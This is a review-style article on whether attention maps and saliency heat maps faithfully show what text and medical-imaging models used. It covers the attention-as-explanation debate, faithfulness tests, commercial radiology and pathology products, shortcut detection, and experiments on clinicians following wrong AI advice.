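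Jain and Wallace acknowledged several limits. Gradients are not a definitive measure of importance either, a long tail of irrelevant words can lower the correlation, and the model might never produce the alternative weights on its own. They had also tested few kinds of attention. Their results show that a heat map of these weights cannot support the claim that the model gave its answer *because* it weighted those words, though they do not show that the highlighted words were unimportant.

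Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently, used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, and ignored any mixing of information between words in earlier layers. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, such as star ratings or question topics. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

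Removing the item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention reflects importance. In 84% to 90% of texts, however, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models mostly spread their attention over ten or fewer sentences. The texts probably often repeated the relevant information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

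The study removed items one at a time, in order of either attention weight or gradient, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip the decision after a few removals. In all 16 models that combined information from different words before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In the models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. In some models, the decision changed only after hundreds of words were removed, and a doctor or a lawyer could not do much with an explanation that long, even if it was faithful. The study covers only text classification, and counts an item as important only if removing it changes the final answer.

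Wiegreffe and Pinter raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's argument. The first was that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, removes the connection to the model that made them interesting. The second was that a model can have more than one good explanation, so finding another does not make the first false. They treat attention as one possible explanation, not the only one.

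"Attention is not not Explanation" reports experiments in which BiLSTM text models had to give every word equal weight. On the two news-type tasks, this hardly changed the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. The paper concludes that these tasks cannot settle whether attention is an explanation, because attention weights cannot explain the predictions of a model that does not need them. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped the model there.

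Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied a lot for diabetes notes labelled negative. This weakens Jain and Wallace's result for those notes, because some of the difference in weights they found would have appeared anyway. It is also a problem for hospitals, since two copies of a product with the same accuracy could highlight different words in the same note.

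Their most interesting experiment gave the weights to a simpler model that looked at each word separately and had to use the weights it received. If the weights contain real information about which words matter, the simple model should do better with them. They also trained a complete rival model to copy the original's outputs while keeping its weights as different as possible, and passed on the rival's weights too. The F1 scores were:

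| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Review sentences | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four tasks, and the rival's were much worse on three, so the weights are not arbitrary. But despite having clearly different weights, the rival models scored about as well as the originals (on diabetes, for instance, both scored 0.775). Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should make researchers hesitate before looking to attention for the one true explanation of a decision.

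The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple model shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task over many notes. A doctor with one patient wants to know whether the model would still have predicted diabetes without the highlighted word. A word can be a good sign of diabetes in general but have made no difference in this case, so the removal experiments are more relevant to that doctor.

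Later work has narrowed the claims on both sides. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) criticises the rival-model test because a rival that has to copy the original's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to learn the same patterns in the data and therefore similar weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The finding that very different weights give the same output therefore looks strongest for simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has pneumonia.

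The title of *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) can mislead, because the study tested Grad-CAM and four other kinds of heat map, all made from an image model with no attention weights. The study split 180 people into nine groups, and the five that saw heat maps were no better than the group that saw no explanation at judging when the model would be right.

### How to test a heat map for faithfulness

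Researchers now use several tests to find out whether a map marks what a model used. The tests apply to any heat map, not only to attention maps.

A *deletion test* removes the parts of the input that the map marks as most important, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence in its answer after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence drops quickly. The result is usually summarized as the area under the curve of confidence against the share of the input removed, and a smaller area is better. An *insertion test* starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the marked parts back, most important first. Confidence should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

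The attention map for the slide with three patches fails the deletion test at the first step. If the program drops patch 1, which has the largest weight, and scales up the other two weights, the score rises from 0.55 to 3.0 and the probability from 63% to 95%. If the program instead removed patches in order of contribution, it would drop patch 2 first, and the probability would fall to 42%.

Removing a patch from an image is harder, because most image models expect a full picture. The patch has to be replaced with black, white, the average grey, random noise or a blurred copy of what was there, and none of these is neutral. Air is black on a chest X-ray, so the model may mistake a black square in the lung for healthy lung or even for the air around a collapsed one. A white square may look like pneumonia, while blurring leaves a large cloudy area more or less intact. Any of these replacements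 can also produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may then fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed.

The way a patch is removed can reverse the result of the test. In the slide example, there are at least three ways to remove patch 1. Setting its weight to zero and leaving the others alone gives a probability of 71%. Scaling the others up as well gives 95%. If the program instead paints the patch blank, and the model scores the blank as very healthy tissue (−2) with the same weight of 0.7, the total is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. In this last version, removing the red patch sharply lowers the model's confidence, so the misleading attention map passes the test. Serrano and Smith scaled up the remaining weights so that the model would not have to process a sum smaller than any it had processed in training.

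*Removal with retraining* avoids testing a model on blanked-out images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers remove the marked parts from all the training and test images, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. If it falls a lot, the map had marked useful information. This takes a lot of computation, since every map and every level of removal needs a newly trained model. The test also measures whether the marked parts were useful for the task, while the doctor needs to know what the model in the clinic used. If the disease shows in two places and the map marks only one, the new model can learn from the other, and the map looks worse than it is. The shape of the blanked-out area can also reveal the correct answer to the new model.

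*Parameter randomisation* changes the model instead of the image. Researchers replace the model's learned numbers with random ones, often layer by layer from the output backwards, and draw the map again. This removes what the model had learned about pneumonia. If the new map looks much like the old one, the old map was showing features of the picture, such as edges or pale areas, and not what the model had learned. The test would catch the display imagined earlier that colours any cloudy area of lung. A map that changes has only passed a minimum requirement, since it could still mark the wrong places.

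Studies often disagree about which map is best, partly because they fill in the removed parts of the image differently. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) attributes conflicting results to such inconsistent settings. It compared 13 kinds of heat map on eight image models with the settings held fixed, and one common faithfulness score still barely separated the methods. Attention rollout gave maps that were very stable, meaning they changed little when the image changed slightly, but it located objects poorly. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is good, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable.

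### Repairing the map or changing the model

Recent attempts to improve attention maps either clean up the map after training or change the model so that a faithful map is possible. Ayyar and colleagues take the first approach, running rollout separately for each head, keeping only values well above that head's average, and combining the heads with more weight on those with the strongest peaks. A second version also multiplies the weights by gradients, so that the map depends on the label. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.345 for rollout, 0.323 for the filtered map and 0.282 for the label-dependent version. However, the standard deviation across images was about 0.15 to 0.18, larger than these gains, so a better average does not guarantee a better map for any particular image.

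For tissue slides, Bonnaffé and colleagues combine each patch's attention weight with a prediction for that patch, which supplies the sign that the weight lacks. Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, change the order of the calculation. Their model multiplies each patch by its weight, scores the result, and then adds up the scores. The contribution column in the table above is then exactly what the model computes, even if the scoring step is nonlinear. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes how to display these scores, with separate ranges for patches that count for and against the diagnosis.

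Javed and colleagues report predictive performance similar to that of ordinary slide models, so the usual excuse that explainable models must perform worse does not seem to hold here. However, a model that adds up patch scores cannot easily use patches that are meaningful only in combination. Even an exact heat map also marks only locations. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) therefore build a model around visual concepts that a pathologist can recognise and a user can intervene on, with accuracy comparable to leading slide models (*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*).

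*ReaMIL* (2026) adds patches in order of importance to find the smallest number a slide model needs to reach its decision. This complements the deletion test, because a highlighted patch can be sufficient for a diagnosis and still be unnecessary if ten others show the same thing. *CAR-MIL* (2026) keeps the attention weights but adds a counterfactual constraint on them in training.

These repairs do not help someone whose software shows raw weights, and some newer models cannot produce the familiar map. Of the seven transformer-type models that Nishankar and colleagues tested, six lacked the single summary token that rollout needs. Fewer researchers now read the weights directly, and more treat an attention map as a guess that has to pass a test. Even Ayyar and colleagues, who defend attention maps, put theirs through deletion and insertion tests. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) puts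 medical models that combine images and text through three checks, including one that hides each small square of the image in turn, and every model failed at least one.

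## Heat maps on medical images: do they show what the model used?

The 2019 dispute was about text, and much of the testing since has used ordinary photographs. Several groups have now run similar tests on X-rays, MRI scans, blood cells and tissue slides. Most of these tests use transformers, while most hospital products whose model type is known use convolutional networks, so the results apply only partly to the heat maps doctors see today.

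### Which products show a heat map

In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) reviewed the regulatory summaries of 104 AI products for reading medical images, all cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between January 2016 and October 2023. Most of the products (59%) only flag urgent scans so that a doctor opens them sooner, and put no marks on the image. As a result, most products offered no explanation. Among those that did, the most common type by far was a mark showing where the finding lies, a category that included both boxes and heat maps. Five products described the finding in words, five gave measurements such as its size, and one showed similar earlier cases.

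Lunit, a Korean company, sells a chest X-ray reader called INSIGHT CXR. According to *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, version 2 marks each suspected abnormality with a patch coloured by confidence score, red for high and blue for low. A doctor who has learned to read Grad-CAM could easily think red means that the spot mattered more than the others. According to *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, version 3 uses a convolutional network called ResNet34 and shows a grey map only when the score passes 15%. Both designs avoid the worst of the rescaling problem, because an X-ray with a very low score gets no red patch. In *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 59% of clinicians preferred a colour map and 69% of radiologists preferred a grey one.

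Lunit's mammography product also shows heat maps, with a score from 1 to 100 for each suspicious lesion. The FDA (2026) cleared version 1.1.10 in April 2026. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT MMG*, a summary of the product's regulatory file, describes a deep learning algorithm trained on biopsy-proven cancers, benign lesions and normal tissue. This description does not explain how the software assigns the heat map's colours.

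Galen Second Read, from the Israeli company Ibex, flags prostate biopsy slides that contain suspicious tissue and gives pathologists a heat map of the areas likely to be cancer. The FDA (2025) cleared it in January 2025. Innolitics' *Galen™ Second Read™* identifies the model as a deep convolutional network. Qure.ai's chest X-ray tool also combines several convolutional networks and marks what they detect with a heat map, according to *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)*. ChestEye Quality, a European product from Oxipit, compares an X-ray with the radiologist's written report to find things the radiologist missed. Its heat map is included "for explainability purposes" and helps the reader verify the result, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*.

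A typical convolutional network has no summary token, so its heat maps can't come from summary-token weights. The maps in these products probably come from gradients, from internal features, or from a part of the network that learned to outline lesions. A buyer would have to ask the manufacturer which method a product uses, and might not get a clear answer. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, which looked at 14 certified imaging products from 13 vendors on the European market, reports a general lack of transparency. The method affects how a map should be read, because a network that learned from outlined lesions marks areas it classifies as lesions, while Grad-CAM marks areas that raised a score, which may not be lesions.

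### Whether the colour is in the right place

CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025) reports a 99.6% positive predictive value for Ibex's heat map, meaning that nearly all the tissue it marked as cancer was cancer. That is a good result for a pathologist who has to search a large slide, but it doesn't show which tissue the alert for the slide depended on.

Heat maps on chest X-rays usually locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. The usual benchmark is CheXlocalize, a set of X-rays from Stanford on which one group of radiologists outlined each finding and another group marked its most typical spot. In the first tests on these images, Grad-CAM scored below the radiologists on nine of ten findings. It almost matched them on enlarged hearts, where its hottest point fell inside the outline 90% of the time, against 97% for the radiologists. But an enlarged heart is big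 and always in the same place, so hitting it is weak evidence that the maps are accurate. For lung lesions such as nodules, the figure was only 22%. The maps got worse as findings got smaller, more numerous or more irregular in shape.

Heat maps from newer models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital and checked their Grad-CAM maps on 520 CheXlocalize findings. The hottest point fell inside the finding's outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

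None of those figures is about attention maps, but Chung and colleagues tested them on four sets of images, showing colon polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the gullet, and bone X-rays. Medical experts drew a box around the disease on 50 images from each set. The researchers compared last-layer attention maps with Grad-CAM and with the relevance method of Chefer and colleagues. For each set they trained four copies of the same transformer that differed only in their starting weights. The table shows, for polyps, the share of images in which the hottest point of the map fell inside the expert's box.

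| Starting point of the model | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Attention map | Chefer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled photographs | 99.7% | 38% | 36% | 54% |
| Trained on unlabelled photographs (DINO) | 99.6% | 76% | 68% | 86% |
| Trained to fill in missing parts of photographs (MAE) | 99.6% | 56% | 96% | 98% |
| No earlier training | 96.0% | 64% | 96% | 54% |

The first three models are almost equally accurate, but their attention maps locate the polyp in 36%, 68% and 96% of images. A hospital that chose between them on accuracy would not know how reliably the chosen model's map locates polyps. The least accurate model has one of the two best attention maps.

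Over all four sets, attention maps beat Grad-CAM on this test in 14 of 16 comparisons, so they are a reasonable choice for a designer who wants to point at one spot. The Chefer method was usually better at covering the right area. Both did badly on breast tumours. The hottest point of the attention map landed in the box at most 52% of the time, and the overlap between the marked area and the box (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) was at most 0.08 for every method. These models got about three quarters of the images right, or a little more.

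Chung and colleagues also warn that their boxes on the gullet and bone images took in a lot of healthy tissue, which makes every map look more accurate than it is. Nishankar and colleagues found the same effect with ordinary photographs. When they replaced the boxes with exact outlines, they found that the Grad-CAM family had scored highly mostly because the boxes were easy to hit.

A poor localisation score could also mean that the map misrepresents what the model used, or that the model used the wrong part of the image. Only tests that change the image or the model can distinguish these.

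### Whether the model needed the marked area

*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* applies deletion and insertion tests to microscope images of blood cells and to breast ultrasound images. Barekatain and Glocker adapted four transformers to each task and compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout. Their tables only partly support their conclusion that Grad-CAM was better throughout. It won six of the eight insertion comparisons and tied one, but each method won four of the deletion comparisons. For the Swin model on blood cells, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.82 for Grad-CAM and 0.60 for rollout, so the model stayed confident for a long time as the patches Grad-CAM ranked most important were removed.

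The most faithful maps came from DINO with Grad-CAM, which scored 0.27 on deletion and 0.75 on insertion for the blood cells. Barekatain and Glocker argue that hospitals should consider the quality of explanations as well as accuracy when they choose a model. Following that advice can mean choosing a less accurate model. On breast ultrasound, DINO got 80.8% of the images right and Swin got 89.7%, so choosing DINO for its better maps would mean about nine more wrong answers per hundred images.

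The most thorough test so far is the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, in which seven mapping methods disagreed about a breast with no lesion. They trained a transformer on 792 scans of single breasts to classify each as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested it on 116. For the main results, they removed patches by making the model ignore them in its attention steps, so they didn't have to paint over the scan. Removing patches in random order gave an area of 0.512, where lower is better. The last-layer attention map scored 0.407 and attention rollout 0.413. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied for the best score, 0.336.

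The attention maps did pick out patches that mattered to the model, and they achieved about 60% of the best methods' improvement over chance. Part of the remaining gap arises because the gradient maps are specific to a label and the attention maps are not. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient map over the three labels. Gradient rollout then scored 0.409, level with plain attention, and Grad-CAM worsened to 0.475, well behind plain attention (lower scores are better).

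The ranking also depended on how the researchers removed the patches. They repeated the test with black squares, with white squares, and with the darkest value found in each scan:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Ignored by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
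| HiResCAM (a Grad-CAM variant) | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black squares, the best map is barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. The black was far darker than anything in the real scans, so the model probably lost confidence as soon as any squares appeared, wherever they were. A manufacturer who tested only with black squares could conclude that all heat maps are worthless, while one who filled the squares with the darkest value in each scan could report a clear advantage for Grad-CAM.

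The model was weak. It classified 57% of the scans correctly, compared with about a third for guessing among the three classes, and recognised only 53% of the cancers. Poolpol and colleagues answer that a weak model is a fair subject because faithfulness is about what a model does, whether or not it does it well. That is true, but a stronger model may rely on small, sharp signs of a tumour where a weak one relies on a vague overall impression. This could change the ranking of the maps, and the researchers accept that they can't tell whether it would.

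The best result for attention maps comes from a chest X-ray study, *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023), which trained a vision transformer on four public X-ray collections to recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Its map uses a form of gradient attention rollout rather than raw attention weights. To test the map, the researchers replaced patches of each image with pieces of an X-ray to which the model gave no chance of a collapsed lung. When they replaced the most important patches first, the areas under the confidence curve (lower is better) on three test sets were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 for the attention-based map and 0.12, 0.12 and 0.09 for Grad-CAM. Replacing the least important patches first should leave confidence high, and the attention-based map again did better, for example scoring 0.67 against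 0.37.

Attention with gradients thus clearly won in one of the three studies of similar maps, tied in another, and had mixed results in the third. Wollek and colleagues think their map did better because it draws on many layers while Grad-CAM uses one. The choice of that layer may also matter, since each group attached Grad-CAM to its own model in its own way. A hospital can't assume that the method that did best on someone else's X-rays will do best on its own scanner's images, and would have to repeat the test on the model it bought.

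The attention-based map did best in the removal tests, but most of the area it highlighted lay outside the disease. Wollek and colleagues measured how much of the highlighted area fell inside the radiologists' outline of the collapsed lung, averaged over many cut-offs. On the three test sets, the share was 16%, 26% and 33% for the attention-based map and 11%, 14% and 22% for Grad-CAM. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, so coarse patches may have spread the highlighting past the outline, or the model may have been using something other than the lung.

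### Attention on tissue slides

On tissue slides, each weight belongs to one tile, but the usual display adds a distortion. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), which introduced a popular slide model called CLAM, colours each tile by the percentile rank of its weight within the slide. On a slide with 20,000 tiles, 200 will always be in the top 1% and get the hottest colour, whether or not the slide contains any cancer. Ranking also hides how much the weights differ, so the top tile looks the same whether its weight is a hundred times the next tile's or only slightly larger.

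*GCE-MIL* tests whether the tiles with the most attention support the prediction, using nine slide models on nine datasets. When the models were given only these tiles, their F1 score fell by 0.078 on average. When the researchers removed these tiles and kept the rest, it fell by only 0.033. So the highlighted tiles alone were not quite enough to maintain performance, and the models did almost as well without them.

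Redundancy explains much of this. In one collection of breast tissue slides, 73% had at least two separate groups of eight tiles that were each enough for the model to make its prediction, with the probability dropping by no more than 0.05. The heat map ranks all the tiles in a single list, so a pathologist can't tell from it that more than one group was enough.

The weights did better than chance, though. When only the eight highest-weighted tiles were kept, the model's probability fell by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.176 for eight random tiles. The drop was only 0.018 for eight tiles found by searching directly for a set sufficient for the model's prediction. A pathologist with little time would still do better to start with the red tiles than anywhere else, as long as they don't use the red to decide when to stop looking.

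The map also depends on when training ends. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, followed the attention weights of four slide models during training on two public datasets. The weights kept fluctuating from one pass through the training slides to the next without settling, so stopping a few passes later might have produced a different heat map. The paper's remedy, which included steadying the weights with a second, slower-changing copy of the model, also improved predictions, raising F1 by up to 10.73%.

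### Whether a sensible map means a correct answer

Doctors often trust a model's answer more if its heat map highlights the places where they would have looked. Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023) tested this way of checking a model in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (This is not the Kobayashi who studied BERT.) They used records of 900 rectal cancer patients from one Japanese centre to build a transformer that predicts whether the cancer has spread to lymph nodes in the pelvis. Its inputs were an MRI scan and 18 clinical items, such as age and tumour markers in the blood. They made the heat maps with the attention-based Chefer method.

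A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist, each with more than ten years of experience, agreed on a score for every map without knowing how the case had turned out. A map got the best score if the colour was concentrated where the pelvic lymph nodes lie, and the worst if it was stronger elsewhere. Of the 100 test patients, 18 had maps with the best score and 38 had maps with the worst. The score had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was right (0.03, p = 0.78).

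The three doctors also ranked all 18 clinical items by their relevance to spread, and the researchers compared that ranking with the model's attention to each item. The two rankings again had little in common, with an average rank correlation of 0.11, and the model was not right more often for patients where they matched better.

Kobayashi and colleagues did find a simpler signal of whether the model was right. They ran it 100 times for each patient on slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the scan and measured how much its answer varied. An uncertainty score based on this variation had a correlation of −0.30 with being right, so steadier predictions were more often correct. Adding the doctors' scores for the maps changed the correlation to −0.28, which is no gain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the model's ability to tell spread from no spread was 0.97 for the 20 patients with the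 steadiest predictions and 0.68 for all 100 patients.

This test was small and could have missed a modest link between sensible maps and correct answers. The model was also mediocre, getting 60 of the 100 patients right. The doctors judged only whether the colour was in the right region, not whether it marked the right node. But the result agrees with the much larger chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues.

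The researchers examined 303,768 yes-or-no decisions by each of their two models, on images from the hospital that supplied the training images, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to catch. For each map, they divided the chest's share of the heat by its share of the picture. Evenly spread heat gives a value of 1, while a chest that fills half the picture and contains 80% of the heat gives 1.6. They did this for Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, but not for attention maps.

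Maps for correct and false alarms looked alike. With the convolutional network, the typical value was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both. The researchers then measured how well the value separated correct from false alarms, again on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi, while the model's confidence scored 0.646, 0.607 and 0.685. Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence raised the detector's score by at most 0.011 at any hospital with either model.

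Using the heat maps made the detector worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, maps with more heat on the chest had gone with slightly more errors, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such maps went with fewer errors. The researchers attributed most of the reversal to a different mix of findings at each site. Of all the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most heat on the chest reduced it to 50.3%.

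For this type of network, some algebra explains why the map is a poor second opinion. The score for a disease is an average over the squares of the final grid plus a constant. If M(u, v) is the value of the class activation map in the square at row u and column v, N is the number of squares, z is the score and b is the constant, then:

sum of M(u, v) over all squares = N × (z − b)

The map spreads the model's score over the picture, so a false alarm with a high score must show a lot of heat, just as a correct alarm does. The map adds only the location of the heat. Whatever fooled the model is usually in the chest too, because things that resemble pneumonia are found there. The same problem appears in a breast ultrasound, one of Barekatain and Glocker's examples. The model called a benign lump malignant with 79% confidence, and its heat map lay squarely on the lump.

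Chapagai and colleagues used a coarse measure that can't detect heat on the wrong part of the lung, which a radiologist might notice. Some of the "errors" at the training hospital may be errors in its labels, which software extracted from written reports. Still, doctors can reasonably treat a well-placed patch as weak evidence by default, and the confidence score beside it as a better warning, though not a strong one.

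### When a map exposed a shortcut

Heat maps have been better at revealing faults in a model than at explaining single answers. Wollek and colleagues noticed that on some X-rays the maps highlighted the tube used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) instead of the lung. Both the attention-based map and Grad-CAM revealed what the researchers call "a strong bias towards pneumothorax tubes". The model probably did use the tube, since two methods that produce different maps agreed on it and the attention-based one had done well in the removal tests.

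Performance scores alone would have hidden this. The transformer scored 0.95 for collapsed lung on one test set, against 0.83 for a convolutional network. A buyer who saw only those numbers would have picked the transformer without knowing that it might do worse on patients who had not yet been treated. The three radiologists who took part said afterwards that the maps helped them judge the model's strengths and weaknesses, and they mentioned the tube in particular. They rated 47% of the attention-based maps useful, against 39% of the Grad-CAM maps. Almost all of the gap came from cases where the model was wrong, in which they found 45% of the attention-based maps and 30% of the Grad-CAM maps useful.

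A map like this raises the suspicion that the model relies on the drain, but somebody still has to check. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) provides labels that show which patients with a collapsed lung in a large public collection already had a drain. A developer can use them to compare how often the model finds the condition in patients with and without one. The comparison doesn't require a heat map, but a map is an easy way to get the idea of checking for the drain.

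The same paper lists other known shortcuts, such as pen marks on photographs of skin lesions and the position of the patient in X-rays for COVID-19. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) adds the small lettered markers that identify a hospital. A heat map can highlight pen marks, markers and drains because each is in a specific place in the image. A patient's position and a scanner's settings slightly change the whole image. A model that relies on those changes would probably give a scattered map that looks like noise, or one that happens to highlight the lung. Maps that highlight no shortcuts therefore do not prove that a model uses none.

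Some developers now try to remove shortcuts by using the heat map in training. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. They penalized the models whenever the Grad-CAM heat for a finding fell outside its box. The share of heat inside the boxes rose from 5% to 14%, depending on the model, to between 40% and 63%, while the models' accuracy changed much less.

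Faruqui and Dubey say that this shows better agreement with the boxes, not that the maps are faithful. Because training acted directly on the map, a model could learn to move its heat into the box while still using the drain in ways that Grad-CAM does not detect. The map would then look right to doctors, who could no longer use it to spot the fault it had been good at exposing. Before trusting such a model, a hospital should test it on patients who have no drain.

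## What clinicians do with heat maps when the AI is wrong

The radiologists who rated Wollek and colleagues' heat maps noticed that the model was relying on chest tubes, but their job was to judge the maps, and they had a whole set to look through. A doctor on a ward has a single map for a single patient and has to notice that the AI's answer is wrong. Researchers test whether a map helps with that by giving doctors advice known to be wrong, with a heat map for some doctors or cases and without one for others. In most of these experiments the map made little difference. In one, which came out in May 2026, radiologists who had heat maps followed wrong advice about half as often.

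### How to score a doctor who gets AI advice

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether doctors catch errors, because AI advice is usually right and those cases dominate the average. An experiment needs at least four numbers: the doctors' accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong, each with and without the display. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, adding the display changes overall accuracy by:

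(1 − e) × [change when the advice is right] + e × [change when the advice is wrong]

Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a heat map raises doctors' accuracy by 5 points when the advice is right but lowers it by 20 points when the advice is wrong. The overall change is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +2.5 points. A hospital that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the map helps, even though its doctors would catch fewer of the AI's errors. A display can also make doctors distrust all advice, in which case they would do better when the AI is wrong and worse when it is right.

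Some studies measure how often doctors agree with the AI instead of how often they are right. When the AI is wrong on a yes-or-no question, a doctor who agrees with it is wrong and one who disagrees is right, so the two measures are equivalent. On a scale with several grades, a doctor can reject the AI's wrong grade and still pick another wrong one.

Comparing against doctors working without AI also helps show how much harm wrong advice does. Many studies report only the gap between doctors' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, which is larger than the harm because right advice raises accuracy.

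### Following wrong advice without a heat map

Doctors often follow wrong advice even when it is only a label. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and its main grades run from 1 (nothing abnormal) to 5 (very probably cancer). The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

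| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The set-up probably exaggerates the effect, because people are likely to stop checking after the AI gives ten right answers in a row. The radiologists also did not read the mammograms without the AI for comparison.

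Marks on the image can have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without the AI's marks, some of which pointed to harmless quirks of the vessels. Inexperienced readers called the scans with these false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers stayed at 19, doing better than the most experienced group in the mammogram study, though this test was much smaller.

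An AI can also be wrong by marking nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed something and 14 with false alarms. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. A heat map is unlikely to help with this kind of error. Lunit's chest X-ray product, for example, shows no map when the model's score is low, so the doctor has nothing to inspect when the model has missed a disease.

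### Adding a heat map to wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment on whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty model. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that was systematically biased. The researchers chose at random which participants also saw image-based explanations (heat maps over the X-ray). The clinicians' accuracy was:

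| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points with the biased model compared with having no AI. Adding the heat maps recovered 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that the maps recover almost two thirds of the loss, but it makes a full recovery unlikely. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the team's conclusion that clinicians may not be able to serve as a safeguard against flawed AI. An editorial published with the trial added that time pressure would probably make matters worse.

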